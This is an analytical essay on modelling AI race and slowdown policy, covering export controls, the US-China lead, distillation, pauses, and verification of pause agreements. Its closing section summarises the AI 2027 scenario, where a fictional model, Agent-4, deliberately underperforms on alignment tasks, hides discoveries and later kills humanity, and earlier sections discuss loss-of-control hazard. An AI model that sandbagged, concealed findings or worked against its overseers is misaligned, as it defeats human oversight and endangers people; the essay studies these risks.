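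Whether export controls speed up this recovery is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials supported H200 sales because they thought access to American chips would slow China's push for independence. IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, and that the Chinese government can guarantee customers for Huawei by restricting imports. Events in 2026 support IFP's view, at least in the short term. As long as manufacturing limits Huawei's output, imported chips add to China's total instead of replacing domestic ones. If Huawei overcomes its memory shortage, the sales it loses to imports could matter more.

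### Does scarcity improve software?

A chip shortage might also lead researchers to find more efficient algorithms. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies were trying to get more performance out of limited computing resources, partly because of export controls. Epoch AI sees a similar incentive to improve the software for Huawei's chips. As more companies use the chips, they find problems that Huawei can fix.

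ChinaTalk doubts that chip scarcity gives China an advantage in algorithms, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also help American companies. It credits China with some important efficiency gains but considers American innovations far more numerous.

Chan's evidence shows where Chinese companies direct their effort, but not that they make faster progress than they would with more chips. Better software for Huawei's chips makes each of those chips more useful but doesn't help companies that use Nvidia's. A reasonable simulation would therefore let $q$ rise over time and give China no general bonus in software efficiency.

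### The effect on the world's earliest date

An export control can delay AI in the restricted country without delaying it anywhere else. If the United States and China are the only contenders, the world's earliest date for a milestone is

$$t_{\text{world}} = \min(t_{\text{US}},\, t_{\text{China}})$$

Suppose an American company would reach ASI in January 2030 and a Chinese company in January 2031. A control that delays the Chinese company by a year doubles the American lead to two years, but the first ASI still arrives in January 2030. If the Chinese company would instead have reached ASI in October 2029, the same control would delay the first ASI by only three months, because the American company would still reach it in January 2030.

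Export controls may even bring the earliest date forward. According to CNAS (2026), chip production now limits the expansion of AI computing, so a chip that China can't buy probably goes to someone else. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center sales next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects no loss of revenue because it has a backlog of other orders.

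At Dean's projected 2027 price of $15,000 per H100e, the sales Jefferies forecast would amount to 3 to 4 million H100e. If American companies bought all of these chips, their compute would rise by around 11% from its end-of-2026 level. Under the rule that each doubling of compute advances AI by about three months, this would advance American AI by roughly two weeks. The gain would be larger if the leading company got most of the chips, and smaller if they went to buyers that don't develop advanced AI.

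## Regulation by one country in a model of one world economy

*GATE* and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model each contain only one economy, with a single planner in *GATE* and a single GDP in Davidson's model. Neither can represent an American law that doesn't restrict China. The modeler has to apply the law worldwide, apply a weaker version worldwide, or leave it out.

### Averaging two countries

Suppose one country has 70% of the world's frontier compute and halves its use, while a rival has the other 30% and changes nothing. The obvious way to enter this in a one-economy model is to average, which gives a 35% cut in world compute. With $z = 0.55$ and $b = 1$, the slowdown formula for compute cuts gives a different answer for each option:

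| How the modeler enters the rule | Cut in world compute | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| As a global rule | 50% | 1.7 |
| As an average | 35% | 1.4 |
| Not at all | 0% | 1.0 |

The regulated country slows by a factor of 1.7 and its rival doesn't slow at all, so the average describes neither of them. The averaged run also pools their chips into 65 units of compute, whereas the two countries have 35 and 30 and would not share a training run.

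A 35% world cut could also mean that a country with 35% of the world's compute stopped using it. The average would be the same, but a leader with the other 65% would continue at full speed.

In the original example, the regulated country still leads its rival by 35 units to 30. If a seventh of the chips it stopped using went to the rival, the two would be level. In the averaged run, the only change would be a fall in the world cut from 35% to 30%. GATE can't generate such a transfer because it has no prices.

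### Two compute paths and a copying term

To find out who leads after the rule takes effect, the modeler needs at least a compute path and a software level for each country, plus a term for what the follower learns from the leader. The leader's software efficiency, $S_L$, grows through its own research. The follower's could grow as follows:

$$\frac{S_F'}{S_F} = r_F + \kappa\,\ln\frac{S_L}{S_F}$$

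Here $r_F$ is the growth from the follower's own research, which depends on its compute, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly copying closes the gap. The copying term falls to zero when the two countries are level, so copying alone never takes the follower past the leader. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the follower to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly gave a similar reason for banning his AI division from copying other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

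A full simulation would combine each country's software with its training compute. For a rough answer, it is enough to treat capability as one quantity and measure the lead, $\ell$, in months of progress at the leader's old pace:

$$\ell' = v - (1-\phi) - \phi\,\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Under the rule, the leader moves at a fraction $v$ of its old speed. Before the rule, its lead is $\ell_0$ and the follower gets a share $\phi$ of its progress from copying. Without the rule, $v = 1$ and the lead stays at $\ell_0$.

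The follower eventually overtakes if its own research is faster than the slowed leader, that is, if $1-\phi > v$. Halving the leader's compute lowers $v$ to about 0.59. The follower therefore overtakes if copying supplied less than about 41% of its progress, and stays behind if copying supplied more. With an initial lead of seven months, the equation gives these results:

| Share of follower's progress from copying | Leader halves its compute | Leader stops completely |
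|---|---|---|
| None | Follower overtakes after 17 months | Follower catches up after 7 months |
| 25% | Follower overtakes after 26 months | After 8 months |
| 50% | Lead shrinks to about 1 month | After 10 months |
| 75% | Lead shrinks to about 3 months | After 13 months |

The equation keeps the follower's own research speed constant, which probably makes heavy copying look too reassuring, because a follower with nothing new to copy could put more effort into original work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu already use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they would have some research to build on.

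### Chips, money and staff that move

Relocation speeds up the follower's own research, which counteracts the effect of copying. If a quarter of the chips freed in the 70–30 example went to the rival, its compute would rise by 29% and its own research would speed up by about a fifth. A follower that had relied on copying for half its progress would then eventually overtake the leader instead of settling a month behind.

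Export controls block much of this movement between the United States and China, and limiting how companies use their chips doesn't put any chips on the market. But companies look for ways around local restrictions. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried harder to rent computing power in Europe after the American rule on rented compute took effect in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A consultant quoted in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan.

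An American company under a domestic compute cap would have the same incentive, and its investors might prefer to fund data centers abroad. The modeler therefore needs to know whether the law applies to American companies everywhere or only to data centers in the United States. If it applies only to data centers in the United States, some of the apparent cut in compute is compute that has moved to other countries.

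Staff seem less likely to move. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian concludes that any brain drain would be too small to matter during a slowdown, and that China's abundant electricity would not help much while the country lacks advanced chips. But the evidence on staff comes from years when American companies offered the best conditions for research, and a strict cap on research compute would make those companies less attractive.

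### How far ahead the United States is

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes two ways to measure a lead. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Most published figures are backward-looking, but a leader that is thinking of stopping needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is longer if the follower has been relying on copying.

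Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased that lead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

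These comparisons may understate the lead because they depend on public releases. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis suggests adding about two months to the lead to account for this.

The same analysis estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. The analysis bases this difference mainly on estimates from IFP. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, without accounting for copying. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, it estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

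ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat larger. A company that stays a few months behind can buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of their original price and learn which research ideas worked. It may also steal secrets or entire models.

If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, the 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold saving in compute. That agrees with Epoch AI's judgment that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. Epoch AI expects copying research ideas to help much less, because leading companies can copy the follower's ideas too, and the follower still needs perhaps three months to train a new model with the ideas it copies.

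The 13-month figure is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, and copying would have to explain much more of China's progress than IFP estimates. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a lower figure. Hindustan Times reports that the current gap is three to six months and that he estimates it could almost double without distillation.

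Direct evidence on distillation is mixed. Anthropic says distillation is one reason Chinese companies have stayed close, along with their talent and their use of export-control loopholes, but Anthropic competes with those companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the actual effect of the campaigns Anthropic exposed as very mixed. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

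New safeguards against distillation now offer a better test. Anthropic reports that they have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90% to 99%. In November, Zhipu missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, and an anonymous source told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The rule on rented compute took effect in the same month, which makes $\phi$ harder to estimate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to slow intermediate releases first, and the loss of rented compute to hurt the large training runs behind flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

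Copying is unlikely to fall to zero. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably won't remove the incentive to distill. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and the tools it uses. ChinaTalk argues that China has copied most in agentic coding, where AI writes and tests software with little supervision, and is closest to the United States there. Coding is also the skill that starts takeoff in the AI Futures Model, so the average US lead across many tests may overstate the US lead in coding.

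### What an American slowdown would do

As with export controls, the world's first ASI arrives on the earlier of the two countries' dates. If the United States leads, a rule that delays American ASI by $d$ months therefore delays the first ASI by only $\min(d,\,f)$ months, where $f$ is the number of months between the original American date and the Chinese date. In a one-economy model, the delay is the full $d$ months. For example, a tenfold compute cut that stretches takeoff from six months to three years delays American ASI by 30 months. If China would reach ASI 14 months after the original American date, the first ASI is Chinese and arrives only 14 months later than it would have without the rule.

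ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to erase much of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. IFP's conversion supports this for Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap capabilities research at 15% of compute. The cap would reduce the compute advantage from 16-fold to 3.6-fold, which would shorten the 13-month lead by about seven months. But that calculation leaves out the slowdown in algorithmic research from having less compute. Larsen and Dean themselves estimate a delay of about a year, which would use up nearly all of a 13-to-14-month lead. Much stricter limits would probably need Chinese cooperation, or a way to relax them quickly.

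Release delays work differently. If American companies hold each new model for six more months of safety testing, their internal progress continues, but Chinese companies have to learn from older models. In the toy equation, the true lead eventually grows by the full six months if copying depends only on released models. If China doesn't copy at all, the true lead stays the same and Chinese models gain six months on the American models that the public can use. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. Theft would weaken the effect because thieves don't have to wait for a release.

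A release delay gives testers more time with each model but doesn't slow takeoff inside the company, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. ChinaTalk also warns that nobody knows what form a slowdown would take, and that its two scenarios stand in for a wide range of proposals.

The AI Futures Project starts from similar numbers. It puts the current US lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. In the toy equation, a seven-month lead and a year to catch up imply that about 70% of China's progress comes from copying.

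The group supports a domestic slowdown, partly because China might follow the example and partly because the United States could speed up again if China came close. It also thinks poor security weakens the case for racing, since China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security might even give the United States a larger lead at that stage.

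However, the group expects a domestic slowdown to gain at most about a year, compared with years or even decades for an international agreement. Lifland wrote in December 2026 that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He and ChinaTalk therefore disagree more about whether a year is enough than about the length of the lead.

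Others expect a unilateral slowdown to hand the lead to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the US couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report that cites Reuters. Sacks argued that "every month counts", but 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* replies that China couldn't keep up without American help. Amodei supports slowing down, but only by as much as democracies' lead allows. Qian quotes his warning that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will otherwise pull ahead.

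In the two-country equation, the pessimistic view corresponds to little or no copying. Even then, a leader that halved its compute would stay ahead for 17 months, so a short or moderate slowdown alone would not lose the race. The pessimists' case is stronger if chips and researchers move abroad, or if the United States can't reverse the policy once China gets close. Qian sees a different obstacle, which is that people in Washington said the United States should slow down once it was further ahead, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough.

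Amodei wants to widen the lead first, through measures such as stricter export controls and action against distillation. A modeler should avoid counting the benefit of blocking distillation twice. Blocking it might lengthen the lead from seven months to 13 or 14, but a leader that stops development also stops producing new models to copy, so the follower would need much longer than seven months to catch up even without a block. At a copying share of 75%, the toy equation puts that time at 13 months, so a block would add little.

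Many rules would have a much smaller effect on the race. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* notes that governments can encourage incident reporting and clarify liability without slowing domestic progress, and that limits on publishing research would slow foreign companies more than American ones. A modeler would represent the publication limits by lowering $\kappa$, not by cutting compute. Astral Codex Ten considers the cost of safety rules so small compared with the American lead that even the direction of their effect is uncertain. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* doubts that China will be content to follow, and objects that compliance work can slow a company far more than its direct cost suggests. If the objection about compliance is right, a modeler who represents a rule only by the money or compute it uses will underestimate $d$.

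## Temporary pauses and the speed of progress after they end

A temporary pause is the simplest of the four options for American regulation that the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026. Companies would stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. But a twelve-month pause would probably delay later milestones by less than twelve months, because some inputs to AI progress can keep growing during the pause.

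To estimate the delay, a modeler has to decide what happens to four activities:

- **Chip production.** If companies keep installing new chips, they build up a compute overhang, and research restarts with more compute than it had before the pause.
- **Algorithm research.** Researchers can look for better algorithms in small experiments or on paper. The company then has improvements ready to use in its next large model, which amounts to a software overhang.
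- **Data preparation.** Companies can collect, generate and check training data during the pause and train on it afterward.
- **Safety research.** It can make later models less dangerous, which is the main reason to pause. It also speeds up later progress if some of its findings make AI more capable.

### Three versions of a twelve-month pause

Suppose a company's yearly training compute and its software efficiency both triple every year, so its effective compute grows ninefold per year. It is 18 months away from a milestone that requires 27 times its current effective compute. The government then orders a 12-month pause.

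The delay depends on what the order covers. The table weights each FLOP by the software efficiency on the day the company uses it, as in the corrected equation for compute cuts.

| What stops | What keeps growing | Speed of training progress at restart | From restart to milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | Unchanged | 18 months | 12 months |
| Training only | Chips and software | 9 times as fast | 7.4 months | 1.4 months |
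| All capabilities research | Chips | 3 times as fast | 12.4 months | 6.4 months |

The last row works as follows. If the company starts with 1 unit of effective compute, it is adding 2.2 units a year when the pause begins. Its chips triple during the pause, so it restarts at 6.6 units a year, and from then on this rate grows ninefold a year, as it did before. After $s$ years, its effective compute is

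$$1 + 3\,(9^s - 1)$$

This reaches 27 when $s$ is 1.03 years, or 12.4 months. The company therefore hits the milestone 24.4 months after the pause began, instead of 18.

The pause delays nearer milestones more because the company has less time to catch up. A milestone that was six months away would arrive 8.8 months late. For very distant milestones, the delay approaches six months, because chips and software each supplied half of the growth and the pause stopped only software progress. The example leaves out that the larger chip stock would also speed up experiments after the restart, so the actual delay would be somewhat shorter.

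The training-only result is less certain. It assumes that software improves at its usual pace even though the AI that helps with research has stopped getting better. If software improved at half its usual rate during the pause, the delay would be 3.8 months. But the company could use its idle training chips for experiments, which would speed up software progress.

### Catching up during takeoff

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a preprint from October revised in November, Gan (2026) simulates the last kind of pause and estimates its effect on the risk of catastrophe. He uses the takeoff model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, with an 18-month takeoff at full speed and compute that doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so at any given level of capability it doubles every year.

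If the company pauses for the first twelve months, it restarts at twice its original research speed and needs 11.2 more months. Takeoff ends after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause.

Gan's equations also give the delay for other pauses. If a milestone would have arrived $t_0$ years into takeoff, a pause that starts after $z$ years and lasts $d$ years moves it to $t_p$, where

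$$2^{t_p} = 2^{t_0} + 2^{z}\,(2^{d}-1)$$

| Pause | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 12 months, from the start | 5.2 months |
| 24 months, from the start | 12.5 months |
| 12 months, from month 10 | 8.5 months |

Even when takeoff ends only five months late, the milestones just after the pause arrive almost a year late. A rival could overtake the company in that period, so Gan measures how far a policy sets the company back in the race by the longest delay to any milestone, not by the delay at the end of takeoff.

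### Holding a model and moving to a stronger one

A catastrophe in Gan's scenario means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. He divides the danger into two parts. State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows yet. Together they give the hazard rate

$$\lambda = \big[\,h(F) + k(F)\,F'\,\big]\,e^{-S}$$

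Here $F$ is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 during takeoff, and $F'$ is how fast it rises. State hazard is $h$, and $k$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge $S$ reduces both hazards in the same proportion. If the total hazard over the takeoff is $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$.

At full speed, $H$ is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability. The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and others are much less pessimistic. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. He splits the hazard equally between state and step and assumes that three-quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only about three months to cross at full speed.

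### A pause in which safety research achieves nothing

Gan finds that an early pause lowers risk even if safety research produces no knowledge. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 of hazard while the company waits, because the first model's state hazard is only 0.00235 a month. Faster progress after the pause reduces hazard by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

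The saving comes from spending less time with dangerous models, because the company's larger stock of chips gets it through each level in the second half of the capability range in 26% to 30% less time. The pause adds more time with a fairly safe model than it removes with very dangerous ones.

The later a pause starts, the more dangerous the model is during it. A pause that starts at month 12.8, when the model's state hazard has risen to about 0.022 a month, adds as much risk as it removes, and any later pause raises the risk overall. In a version with a 36-month takeoff, the pause at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 percentage points, and a pause raises the risk only if it starts after month 30.

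The result depends heavily on how the danger rises with capability. If every model had the same state hazard, the pause would increase risk, because takeoff would last 5.2 months longer. The result also requires compute to keep growing during the pause. With a fixed stock of chips, the company would restart at its old speed, and the pause's only effect would be to add the 0.0282.

Gan also assumes that step hazard per month rises in proportion to speed. Moving twice as fast then doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months, so the total stays the same and catching up appears to add no danger. But a company that moves twice as fast may also test its models less carefully, which could more than double the danger per month.

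If step hazard instead rose with the square of speed, with the same total at full speed, the faster progress after the pause would add at least 0.245 of step hazard. That is more than the 0.173 the pause avoids, so the early pause would make catastrophe more likely. Gan acknowledges that a steeper relationship could have this effect, but no measurements show which relationship is right.

### A pause that produces safety knowledge

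In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He calculated this number from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, treating the regime as a twelve-month pause during which chips stop accumulating. The number is therefore an inference from that judgment and not a measurement of safety research.

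If the company afterward follows the same path as it would have without the pause, a short pause lowers risk when

$$mA > w$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained per month, $A$ is the hazard still to come, and $w$ is the current state hazard. At the start of takeoff, the benefit is about 0.119 a month and the cost about 0.002. By month 15.9, the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the hazard lies ahead, that waiting no longer pays.

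The effect of a pause on the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how the company uses its compute during the pause. When each type of pause starts on its best date, moving research compute to safety lowers that probability by 54.8 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for giving all compute to customers. The 54.8-point reduction falls to 48.7 if a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities.

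A government could prevent the catch-up by limiting research after the pause. Since compute quadruples in twelve months, the company would need only 12.5% of its compute, instead of the original 50%, to progress at its old pace. If the government capped research at that level, every later milestone would arrive exactly twelve months late. The probability of catastrophe is 15% when a pause at the start of takeoff is followed by this limit, and 20% when a similar pause starts at month 1.5 and is followed by unrestricted research.

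An early pause is less clearly the best choice if stronger models make safety research more productive. When Gan let the productivity of this research triple during takeoff and assumed that half of earlier knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best pause started at month 9.2, but that pause lowered the probability by only 3 percentage points more than an immediate one.

The preprint's main question is whether a government can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay. The risk limit in Gan's scenario requires safety research to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. This would take 17.2 months if the company devoted all its compute to safety, and the deadline allows 30 months for the whole takeoff. If safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A year spent entirely on safety, followed by development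 at the old pace, would keep both if productivity is at least 0.69 times what he assumes.

A fixed pause has the same effect on dates however well safety research goes, but its effect on risk varies. Under a risk ceiling, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling causes a delay of 12 months if that research is as productive as assumed and 25 months if it is half as productive.

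### Verification becomes harder as chips accumulate

Compute growth creates another problem when two countries agree to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November preprint, adds a second country to the same takeoff model. Neither preprint has been peer-reviewed. Both are by the same author and share most of their assumptions, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

In the two-country model, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower's growing stock of chips would let it close the gap faster if it cheated. The table shows how long the follower would need to catch up with a leader that stayed paused.

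| Secret advance begins | Time to catch up | The same, if the follower copies nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 3.3 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 1.7 months |

An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Copying makes the time available to discover cheating fall more slowly, because copying doesn't depend on compute.

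Gan then asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month and the other country has $w$ months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is $1-e^{-mw}$. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

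$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})$$

This requires $mw$ to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so $m$ can be at most 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this minimum at month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
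|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The dates mean little outside the example because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost. When he replaced the game's assumed risks with those of his takeoff scenario, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader preferred to keep waiting rather than risk a race, so its threat to restart wasn't credible.

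The monitoring in the game is also weak. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of not being caught in time. A government that found this too risky would need more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner or never start.

Overtaking the leader would not necessarily win the race either. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the start gets ahead temporarily, but the leader restarts and still finishes takeoff first. The deadline for cooperation matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it to gain a military advantage.

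The shrinking response time is more robust than the dates because it follows directly from growing compute. If neither country added chips, the time to catch up would stay the same throughout the pause, at more than twelve months.

### The dispute over building compute

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China. The scenario postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, software progress pauses while the world continues to build data centers. A central disagreement about the plan is whether to stop adding chips too.

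Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that compute growth during the agreement would make a breakdown more dangerous. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, or less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

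The 2040 figure applies the fivefold rule to a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and nobody knows whether the rule holds that far. With Gan's square-root relationship, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even at these slower rates, inspectors and governments would have very little time to react.

Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms as long as they publish them. An international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try.

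How much this matters depends on the risk without a pause. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster changes little. If the risk would have been only 10% because a shortage of compute prevented a software explosion, building so much compute could greatly increase the risk.

The main argument for the extra compute is that it can make AI safer. Forethought accepts that developers could use it to run very large models that reason in readable text. Without it, they might have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

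More compute could also help safety research. In Gan's main scenario, safety research depends on its share of compute, so additional chips don't speed it up. When he let safety research benefit from total compute, the pause that moves research compute to safety lowered the probability of catastrophe by 67.8 percentage points instead of 54.8. That calculation assumes the pause ends as planned, but Forethought's objection is about an agreement that collapses.

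The AI Futures Project answers the objection with a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its own data centers in Canada on the same terms. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan adds that research on legal chips would be fully transparent and that a secret project would be hard to hide.

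Forethought doubts that countries could detect cheating and destroy the data centers within days, but it is more concerned that they might choose not to destroy them. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop China from destroying American data centers after a violation, since China would expect to lose its own.

The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, because a country could use them to rebuild its compute quickly. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval, but governments would have to hand an enormous decision to the technology they were trying to control.

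As an alternative, Forethought proposes banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. This would avoid the compute overhang, but stolen or leaked algorithms could help secret projects. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that algorithm research is harder to monitor than chips, and that better algorithms make any compute that escapes an agreement more powerful.

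Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but would begin by limiting chips, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more data centers later if readable reasoning turned out to be essential, but if they built the data centers first and then couldn't enforce the agreement, they would have to destroy them.

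## Political turning points in AI 2027 and similar scenarios

A written scenario describes one possible future month by month or year by year, so it can include presidents, newspapers and voters without needing equations for them. When the story reaches a decision that could go either way, called a branch point, the authors can write a separate continuation for each option.

Scenario writers choose what people have to decide, when, who decides and what the options are. In the story that follows each option, they change quantities that takeoff models also track, such as compute and the speed of research, so a branch point is an exogenous shock.

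### How AI 2027 reaches its branch point

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By March 2027, OpenBrain's AI can do all of the company's coding. In September, the company has Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human.

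For most of 2027, the American government does little to slow OpenBrain. The President considers nationalizing the company in February but decides to wait. In July, OpenBrain's competitors call for immediate regulation, but the company has too much support from the President for them to succeed. In August, China's proposals for an arms control treaty produce no agreement. Any of these decisions could have been a branch point, but AI 2027 includes only one outcome for each.

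Evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company triggers the branch point. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), as if the model had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. The researchers write a memo about their concerns, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

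The article causes a massive backlash. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to help run OpenBrain.

In AI 2027, the worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. The reader then chooses between two endings, a race and a slowdown.

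The leak and the backlash happen in both endings, so comparing the endings shows only the effect of the committee's decision. Isolating the effect of the backlash would require a third version in which nobody leaks the memo.

### What the committee's decision changes

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and reaches ASI in December 2027. The AI later kills all humans with a bioweapon.

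In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who help show that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries, and the company shuts the model down. It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read.

Safer-1 is also less capable than Agent-4. In the scenario, algorithms improve 70 times as fast with Agent-4's help as they would without AI, but only 20 times as fast with Safer-1's. Algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress in the scenario, and compute keeps growing at its normal pace, so overall progress falls from about 35 times the normal speed to about 10 times.

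| Date in the slowdown ending | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's share of world compute | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 20% | 2 months |
| October, with Agent-4 | 70 | Not given | 20% | 2 months |
| October, with Safer-1 | 20 | Not given | 20% | Shrinking |
| December 2027 | Not given | Not given | 50% | None |
| February 2028 | 200 | 150 | 50% | Small but growing |

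The two-month lead disappears in about two months. The toy equation for a two-country race gives the same result if the leader stops completely and the follower copies nothing. The assumption of no copying fits the story, because the American government catches the last Chinese spy in August.

In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five of OpenBrain's competitors. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%. Under the slowdown formula for compute cuts, with $z = 0.55$ and $b = 1$, 2.5 times as much compute would roughly double OpenBrain's pace in the long run.

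In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches ASI in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. The time from the vote to ASI is about six months instead of two, a slowdown factor of 3. The time from March 2027, when AI takes over coding, to ASI is 13 months instead of nine, a factor of only 1.4.

The two endings of AI 2027 resemble two runs of the same simulation because they share every event before the vote. But the slowdown ending contains two large changes, the switch to a weaker AI and the purchase of the competitors' compute, which together delay ASI by four months. To estimate how much the vote alone delayed ASI, a modeler would have to include the switch without the purchase.

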